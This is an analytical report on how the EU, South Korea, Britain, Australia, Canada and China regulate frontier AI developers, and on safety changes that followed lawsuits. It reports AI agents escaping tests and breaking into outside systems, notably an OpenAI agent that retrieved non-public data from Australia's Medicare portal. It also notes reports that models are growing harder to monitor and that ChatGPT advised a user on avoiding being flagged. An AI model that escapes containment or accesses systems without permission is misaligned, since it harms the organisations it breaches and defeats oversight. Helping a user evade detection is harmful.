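In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. For catastrophic risk, this is nearly equivalent to signing the whole Code, because the other two chapters concern transparency and copyright.

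Meta did not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code but must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show by other means that it does. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing Meta's measures with the Code's. Meta can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the Code, and it may reduce fines for those that carried out their commitments.

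Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company has complied with the law, and even following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own text. Article 55 reserves the "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators would assume a company complies, for companies that follow official European technical standards, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes signatories as having it too.

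A signatory that breaks a commitment in the Code hasn't automatically broken the law. The Commission would have to show that the company also breached the Act. This would probably be easier than it would be against a non-signatory, because a signatory could hardly claim that a precaution it had publicly accepted was unreasonable.

The Commission could formally approve the Code, which would give it "general validity" across the EU. Otherwise the Code is a stopgap until technical standards replace it. Article 55's duties would still apply then, but standards weaker than the Code could make them much easier to satisfy.

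### When European rules apply everywhere

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how companies apply EU rules worldwide without other governments requiring it. In her account, this happens when Europe is too valuable a market to leave, when the EU is able and willing to enforce strict rules, and when the rules protect something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as European consumers. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper or more practical for a company than following two.

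Apple has applied some EU requirements worldwide and others only in the EU. It adopted USB-C charging ports for new iPhones worldwide as an EU deadline approached, because building a separate European phone would have been wasteful. But in 2024 it opened the iPhone to rival app stores only in the EU, since software is easy to vary by where customers live.

Much of the frontier safety work that developers do for the EU also covers American users. A developer that has tested whether a model can help make biological weapons doesn't need to repeat the test for American customers. Security is even harder to limit to one market, because a thief who copied the weights from a data centre in Texas would have the same model that Europeans use. A developer could run weaker misuse filters outside Europe, but once it had built good ones, it would save little by switching them off for Americans and would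 have trouble defending that choice after an attack.

Developers were already doing some of this work without EU pressure. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared a draft of the Code with what leading developers had adopted voluntarily. Where a developer already had a practice in place, following the Code worldwide takes little extra work, but the practice can't be attributed to the Code.

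A model's release is much easier to vary by region. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion a month worldwide, a fifth of it in the EU, and the assessment that the Code requires would take a month longer than the developer had planned. Delaying the release everywhere would cost $1 billion in revenue, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $200 million, so the developer would prefer to release the model in America first. The developer would still complete the assessment, because the Code requires it before a model goes on the EU market, but Americans would already be using the model.

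Developers have often released AI products later in Europe:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to people in 180 countries in May 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had asked for more information.
- OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in the United States and many other countries in December 2024 and in the EU in February 2025.
- Apple brought its AI features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones the following spring. It had blamed the EU's competition rules for the delay.
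- Meta decided in 2024 not to offer the versions of its Llama models that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment.

These cases show that companies do keep AI products out of Europe for a time. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, because they all began before its duties for general-purpose models took effect, and companies mostly cited privacy or competition as their reasons. A two-month wait for Bard is also a small loss for Europeans if the rules make a model safer.

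Meta's approach with Llama is more worrying. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes Europe can avoid responsibility for a model even if someone else later builds it into a product and sells it there. Anyone who downloads the weights elsewhere can still copy them, whatever the licence forbids. If a terrorist outside Europe used the model to make a pathogen, the resulting epidemic could reach Europe. Holding back a dangerous model is therefore the commitment that developers can most easily limit to Europe, even though it is the least useful when limited that way.

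## EU enforcement so far and American resistance

The European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules for frontier developers on 2 August 2026. By 4 December it had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It does not appear to have fined any developer, evaluated a model under its new powers or opened formal proceedings.

### From a request to a fine

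The Commission works through its AI Office and usually starts with its mildest power, the right under Article 91 of the AI Act to request a developer's technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must give its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for false answers, according to Mondaq. The AI Office can also learn what to ask through its confidential tool for whistleblowers at AI companies and its channel for complaints from businesses that build on those companies' models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

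If the answers aren't good enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A regulation in force since 10 August, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), lets the Commission demand, among other things, the model's weights, its source code and any level of access the company's own staff have. Where necessary, the Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing, so that the company can't learn which tests to prepare for.

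Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The two sides may first hold a "structured dialogue". According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), if the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A binding promise to seal test environments might improve safety sooner than a fine that the company spends years appealing.

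Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the full 3% to refusals too. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings.

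Older models have until August 2027 to comply, but the extra time matters little for catastrophic risk because developers replace their best models so quickly. GPT-4o, for example, would have qualified, but OpenAI has already removed it from its consumer app.

### The questions so far

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on 26 August.

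In one group of requests, on safety, the Commission asked selected developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

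The other group, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission's first use of its powers was therefore mostly about copyright, judged by the number of recipients.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions into other organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. "Investigating" may be too strong, because Virkkunen said in Lisbon the following month that such requests always come first and that investigations were "also possible", according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

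All the companies had answered the August safety questions by 6 November, when the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, which ones had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

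Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. In one case, OpenAI's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file the report that the Act required. But the Commission had no power to fine anyone in May, so it may have trouble punishing the omission.

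The public can't yet tell whether the questions have improved safety. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say what the companies had disclosed, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's intrusions began during tests, and some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to them. They rely partly on the Act's exclusion for models used in research or development before they reach the market. The duties also fall only on a "provider", a company that both develops a model and puts it on the market, so they don't cover a company that has only tested a model.

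Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The official's position is narrower than the Commission's general view that developers' duties begin with a model's main training run.

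The lawyers seem to be right about a model that its developer never intends to release, because neither the exclusion nor the definition of a provider mentions effects on the market. The virus comparison is a good reason for the EU to have such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

The Commission has a stronger case when the developer does plan a release. Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that arise during development, which would make little sense if their duties began only at release. The Hugging Face breach also involved two models, one of them unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling the other in Europe, the exception for research wouldn't cover that model.

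Brando Benifei and three other lawmakers agree with Scannell that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. This is awkward for the Commission because Benifei led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. The lawmakers also object that the EU shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm, so European victims may struggle to make up for the gap in the Act's coverage by suing.

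Even if the Commission's position on escaped models is correct, officials could use it only after an escape, not to demand better containment beforehand. In that respect it works more like tort law than like the Code of Practice. It also wouldn't cover an agent that broke into American companies without affecting Europe.

The usual remedies also work poorly. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if nobody can buy it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can say it has fixed the problem or shut the model down. He suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer deals with the safety problems. That would directly address containment, but the developer could challenge the order in court.

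### How large a fine could be

The 3% limit on fines is based on a company's worldwide turnover in the "preceding financial year". In EU competition law, a similar phrase refers to the year before the Commission's decision. If the wording here means the same, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company rises every year the Commission takes to decide.

Anthropic's reported revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million. That is less than a tenth of what the company paid to settle with authors. But it took in about $17 billion between July and September 2026 alone. Suppose that its revenue stays at that level:

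| Year of the decision | Turnover that counts | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $4.6 billion (2025) | $138 million |
| 2027 | At least $34 billion (second half of 2026 alone) | At least $1.02 billion |
| 2028 | $68 billion (2027) | $2.04 billion |

The difference would matter to the developer in the earlier example, which had to decide whether to spend $400 million on a precaution. A $138 million fine wouldn't justify the expense even if the fine were certain, but a 20% chance of a $2.04 billion fine would.

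However, the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of turnover. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Google's parent, Alphabet, at more than €9 billion, so the maximum was more than €30 billion, and the Commission imposed less than 3% of that. The same share of $2.04 billion would cost Anthropic about $60 million.

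Losing access to the EU market could cost Anthropic more than the largest possible fine. If it earned a fifth of its $68 billion there, two months without European sales would cost it about $2.3 billion. But European businesses would lose the model too, which makes the threat harder to carry out.

A penalty could also take years. In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, under another digital law, and it fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, a case against OpenAI that began in January 2027 would end around the start of 2029.

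### What the EU has delayed

European companies have also asked for weaker or later rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

They got only part of what they wanted. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Omnibus left in place the duties of frontier developers and the Commission's power to fine them.

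Some rules became stricter. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent began to apply on 2 December 2026. The AI Office also became responsible for many AI systems that run on their developer's own model, which would include ChatGPT. It can inspect companies' premises in those cases.

The EU had an obvious opportunity to delay the frontier rules and didn't take it, which is good evidence that they will last. But the Omnibus gave the AI Office more work, much of it unrelated to catastrophic risk.

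### Too few inspectors

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express, and only some of them supervise frontier models. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that in July the Commission announced 38 more people to monitor AI companies. The campaign group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

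The Commission can appoint outside experts from its 60-member Scientific Panel to evaluate a model. It must consider whether any independent expert has had a contract with an AI developer in at least the past 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them.

The AI Office has too few specialists, so it has to rely largely on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to learn to check this information, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

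### Pressure from Washington

The American government can retaliate when the EU enforces its rules against American companies. After the Google fine in July, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). He also threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports. Washington has also retaliated against individuals. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the United States.

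Despite this, the Commission fined Google and sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Sending questions carries little risk for Europe, though. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology.

Safety enforcement may provoke Washington less than a fine over Google's business practices. Trump would find it harder to call the Commission's questions an attack on American business, because California and other states are suing OpenAI over some of the same conduct and the FTC is investigating too. European leaders also hope that his party's losses in November will make an international agreement easier, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But Democrats in Congress can't stop him from threatening tariffs.

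The US government can also block the Commission's access to a model. The EU spent months trying to obtain Anthropic's Mythos for testing before the company agreed in June to share it, and AFP links the delay to American export controls. The Commission can now demand access under Article 92 and fine a developer that refuses. If Washington forbade a developer to comply, the developer would have to disobey either the US or the EU. The EU official told AFP that the problem could arise again.

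## Regulators outside the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models in most of the world. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. Governments including those of South Korea and Canada now make demands of American developers. Few of these demands are binding, and even fewer concern mass harm.

### How a foreign state can reach an American company

A parliament can pass a law about what companies do abroad, but enforcing it against a company in San Francisco is harder. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates a victim, but they generally won't collect another country's fines. A foreign regulator therefore needs the developer either to have property it can seize in the regulator's country or to want to keep doing business there.

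Australia had neither when it pursued Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company. In 2021 the country's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview to delete its images of Australians. The commissioner stopped pursuing the company in 2024, although Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

When an AI company has offices or data centres in a country, officials there can seize property and question staff. OpenAI has offices in London, Tokyo and Seoul, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) notes its role in a Sydney data centre. The Australian government also wants companies to train models locally because it expects this to give officials more "access and influence", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But a government may hesitate to punish a company whose investment it is seeking.

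A state can block a service even if its owner has no local assets. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked Elon Musk's social network, X, which had closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. The court also took money from the local accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite company. X named a representative, paid its fines and was back online in less than six weeks.

A developer loses more revenue from a block in a larger market. If Anthropic earned $68 billion a year and 2% of it came from one country, a month's block there would cost it about $113 million. The country's own businesses would also lose access to Claude. For models with downloadable weights, a block can't remove the copies people already have.

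Data-protection law also works best on companies that want to keep operating in the country. In July 2024 Brazil's data-protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts or pay about $9,000 a day. The fine was trivial for Meta, but within two months the company agreed to tell users about the training and let them opt out, and the authority lifted the ban.

The remaining options are weaker. Requiring a local representative gives officials someone to serve orders on, but doesn't give them company money to seize. Governments can threaten executives with prison, but can only jail them if they visit or their own country extradites them. A government can also refuse to buy from a developer that has no local assets, though few governments outside the US buy enough AI for this to matter much.

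### South Korea: a safety duty with tiny fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers foreign companies that serve Korean users and regulates automated decisions in critical sectors, the labelling of AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" AI.

The safety duty is the part of South Korea's law that concerns catastrophic risk. A developer must identify, assess and reduce a model's risks throughout its life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The duty applies to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU's threshold in less than 12 days would take almost four months to reach South Korea's.

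In January, officials believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took several times 10^26 operations, which is above the computing threshold, but the ministry can exempt such a model because it also considers how advanced a model is and how serious its risks are. Developers have released much stronger models since January, so the ministry will find it increasingly hard to maintain that none qualifies.

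Foreign AI companies must also appoint a local representative if they have global revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. OpenAI and Google met these criteria in January, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026). Anthropic probably meets them too, based on its 2025 revenue.

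A separate South Korean consumer-protection law requires large foreign platforms, including OpenAI, to name a representative by 21 January 2027. Companies that don't may face an immediate investigation by the country's Fair Trade Commission, as Lee (2026) reports in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*. The representative will handle consumer disputes and regulators' questions, which might make it easier to get answers from OpenAI but won't make its models safer.

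The AI Basic Act's penalties are very small. The ministry will normally order a company to correct a violation and fine it only if it disobeys. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Almost 20,000 maximum fines would equal the cost of the $400 million precaution in the earlier example. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties, which it may extend.

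South Korea's new AI law may burden small Korean companies more than OpenAI. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) cites a survey of 101 local AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying. It also describes an earlier Korean law that made websites check users' real names. Google responded in 2009 by switching off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube.

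### Britain: access by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often before release, but has no legal right to see them. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models. The agreement wasn't binding, and Politico reported the following spring that several companies had yet to provide access before release.

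The institute therefore has to negotiate. A developer typically lets the institute's specialists query an unreleased model, sometimes with weaker safeguards than the public version. They test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, try to get round its safeguards, and send the developer their findings. The developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

Developers have good reasons to agree. The institute can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that they can't get elsewhere, and it doesn't charge. The British government is also a potential customer, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with it that covered the use of their models in public services.

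The institute's findings have changed safeguards against misuse. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said that one technique for defeating its safeguards had led it to restructure them instead of fixing only that weakness. These are the companies' own accounts, but neither company had much reason to exaggerate how many faults an outsider had found.

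The institute has also published some evidence that safeguards are improving. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way round the first model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to do the same for the second. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

This kind of outside evaluation can prevent catastrophes, but it isn't very durable. A developer can withhold a model, allow too little time for testing, or ignore the results, and the institute can't stop a release. In 2024 ministers promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but they have yet to introduce a bill.

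### Australia: the Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which bases its timeline on government documents released in November.

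OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. But the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past training and test runs |
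| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address for tips from the public about security flaws |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, read the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

The Australian government was also slow. Its cybersecurity staff took four days to confirm the flaw after reading the email, and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until the ninth day. The agency's security chief told a ministerial aide that he would ask OpenAI not to publicise the breach without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

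Sam Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, and the committee had no practical way to compel someone in San Francisco to attend. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

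Kwon said OpenAI now notifies victims immediately, even when it has only partial information, and monitors models in real time during training. An alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. OpenAI could therefore report another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

The difference between the two cases suggests that monitoring matters more than reporting deadlines. A rule that gave OpenAI five days to report a breach after discovering it would have cut 24 days from the delay in the Medicare case, but would not have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed anything. Searching for old breaches is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records.

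#### The legal response

Nobody has prosecuted OpenAI. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Because software chose the target, intent would probably be hard to prove, as it would be under American hacking law.

A government review suggested a new offence that would avoid this problem. A company would be guilty if its model did harm that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence is similar to one for foreign bribery that Australia has had since 2024.

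On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for a safety regulator. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), frontier companies operating in Australia would have to manage serious risks, maintain security controls, let independent experts evaluate their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and adapt as the standards change.

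If Parliament enacts these proposals, Australia could have a clearer rule on containment than the EU. The security controls would apply at "all stages of development and deployment", which should include internal tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests. The Australian government plans to introduce the bill in 2027, but it hasn't said which companies or models would be covered, how large the penalties would be or when the duties would start.

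The announcement also didn't address whether other authorities could use a company's incident report against it, though the review recommended exploring some protection. The question matters to OpenAI, which is already defending lawsuits over its agents in the United States. Even so, Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting.

### Canada: demands without a law

Canada's dispute with OpenAI began over the company's failure to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge killer. Victims' families and British Columbia later sued over the same failure. Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, called the company to Ottawa on 24 February 2026 and demanded "hard proposals". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, warned that the government would act if OpenAI did not change quickly, according to Castanet's *Should the federal government bring in stricter rules about artificial intelligence?*.

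Two days later, OpenAI promised better detection of warning signs, stronger measures against banned users who return, and direct contacts with Canadian authorities. Solomon replied that he had seen no detailed plan for this, according to Castanet's *Solomon to meet OpenAI CEO Altman in wake of mass killings*. He met Altman in early March and supported British Columbia's request for an apology, which Altman later made.

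OpenAI said its new rules would have sent the killer's conversations to the police. The government wanted to know how those rules defined an imminent threat, but it couldn't demand an answer. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, like its British counterpart, depended on the company's consent. In April, Solomon first said the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's safety protocols, then said the two sides were still settling what it would receive, according to Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*.

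By September OpenAI was in direct contact with the national police's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. Solomon's office said it would be "premature" to call this enough, and the institute was still reviewing the company's practices. The office made its statement after Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised the killer how to avoid being flagged again when she was using her second account. According to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, the magazine also said that OpenAI had banned her first account over a planned attack on a well-known shopping mall. If so, a warning in June 2025 could have given the police a specific target to ask her about, though not the school she later attacked.

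Like the Tumbler Ridge suits, the commitments are relevant to catastrophic risk because they could improve how OpenAI detects and reports dangerous users. They came so soon after the meeting that ministers probably deserve some of the credit, though OpenAI was also under heavy criticism in the press.

Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced on 10 June, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, reduce harmful content, and have protocols for users in crisis. Law professor Robert Diab told CityNews that these duties would make cases against AI companies easier to argue (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). But the bill had not passed its second reading by late September, according to Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate discussion*. Two earlier online-harms bills failed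 to become law.

British Columbia's attorney general also wants the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that courts can hold AI companies and their staff accountable. Fraser's office replied that the existing criminal law already applies to technology companies.

### Why China's rules scarcely apply

China regulates chatbots strictly, but its main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there. OpenAI cut off Chinese developers' access to its models in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based, from using its services.

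China's 2023 rules let officials have a foreign service blocked if it breaks them, but that is no threat to a company that already doesn't operate in China. If a Chinese company builds a chatbot on a model that Meta has released openly, the rules apply to the Chinese company.

An escaped AI agent could still break into Chinese computers. China's cybersecurity law allows sanctions against foreigners who attack its networks, including freezing their assets in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic have few assets there. Apple and Tesla have much more to lose in China, but they don't train the leading models.

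### Most binding duties concern something else

Other large markets have binding rules that affect American developers, but these rules do little about catastrophic risk. Since February 2026, India has required platforms to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video and to remove unlawful material within hours of an order. Brazil's main requirements concern personal data and children. Japan's 2025 AI law requires companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines.

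In March 2024, India told platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models. Start-ups and investors protested, and the government dropped the requirement two weeks later.

Sorted by subject, the measures with the most safety relevance are mostly the least binding:

| Subject | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | South Korea's duty for high-performance AI | Binding, but officials said in January that no model qualified |
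| Catastrophic risk | British testing before release | Voluntary |
| Catastrophic risk | Australia's planned duties for frontier companies | Bill due in 2027 |
| Violent users | OpenAI's promises to Canada | Voluntary |
| Harmful chatbot content | Canada's Bill C-34 | Not law as of late September |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Rules in South Korea and India | Binding, with a grace period in South Korea |
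| Privacy and children | Brazilian law | Binding |

Governments have practical reasons to regulate privacy and content first. Their voters complain about deepfakes and harm to children, and an official can check whether an image has a label without access to the model. Judging whether a model could help make a pathogen requires rare expertise and the developer's cooperation.

A breach can change those priorities quickly. Albanese described the direct consequences of the Medicare incident as minor, but his government proposed a frontier safety regulator within two months of learning about it. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so other governments may soon have similar reasons to act.

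## Which safety practices changed, and what came before the change

Frontier developers have changed several safety practices since 2024, often within weeks of a lawsuit or a security breach. The timing alone doesn't show what caused a change, because the company may have planned it months earlier or been reacting to bad press, its own staff or a new state law.

### How to attribute a change

In each case, it matters which practice changed and when, what happened just before, what reason the company gave, and what else could plausibly explain the change. Outside pressure is clearly the cause if a court order or contract requires the practice. It is a likely cause if the company began the work only after the pressure started and then did what the outsiders had asked. The evidence for it is weak if the work was already under way, or if companies under no such pressure made the same change.

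A company that is being sued has a motive not to credit the suit for a safety change, so its stated reasons should be treated with some caution. In California, plaintiffs with a strict liability claim can use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI promised to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Its lawyers would probably have wanted it to say so whether or not the suits had influenced it.

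Comparing dates also misses any safeguard that a developer strengthened because it feared a first lawsuit, since no suit would have come before the change.

### After the death suits

In October 2024, on the day the boy's family filed the Garcia suit, Character.AI introduced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Engineers could hardly have built these measures in a day, so the company had either started earlier or known that a suit was coming.

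The company went much further a year later, announcing on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Australia's eSafety Commissioner confirms that it did so on 25 November. The company expected to lose about a tenth of its 20 million users. It said it had seen critical news reports and "received questions from regulators", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Futurism pointed out that the announcement did not mention the lawsuits or any internal safety research.

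When Character.AI banned teens from talking to its chatbots, several families had already sued and the FTC was making inquiries, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said it would eventually have made the change anyway, according to Deccan Herald. But the pressure may have brought the date forward, and no law required the company to give up so many users. This is good evidence that outside pressure changed a product, though nobody can separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the regulators.

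OpenAI's parental controls are a more mixed case. The company promised them in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. It said it had planned to publish more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it speak sooner. OpenAI came close to admitting that outside events changed the timing, although it was referring to people in crisis and not to legal action.

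A week later, OpenAI said in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it had begun building tools for families earlier that year, and gave itself a month to release them. It launched the parental controls on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT won't work, and receive an alert if a reviewer sees signs of acute distress. The teenager has to accept the link and can later remove it, but the parent is then told.

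The Raines' suit probably sped up this work, but it was not the only pressure. Character.AI had introduced similar controls in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it had consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who at the time could still have objected to its restructuring. Meta, which was not a defendant in the chatbot death suits, announced parental controls for its own AI characters that October.

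That autumn, OpenAI promised versions of the age verification, parental controls and alerts that the Raines had demanded. It did not promise any version of two other demands, which would have limited its discretion more: that ChatGPT automatically end conversations about suicide methods, and that an independent monitor audit the company.

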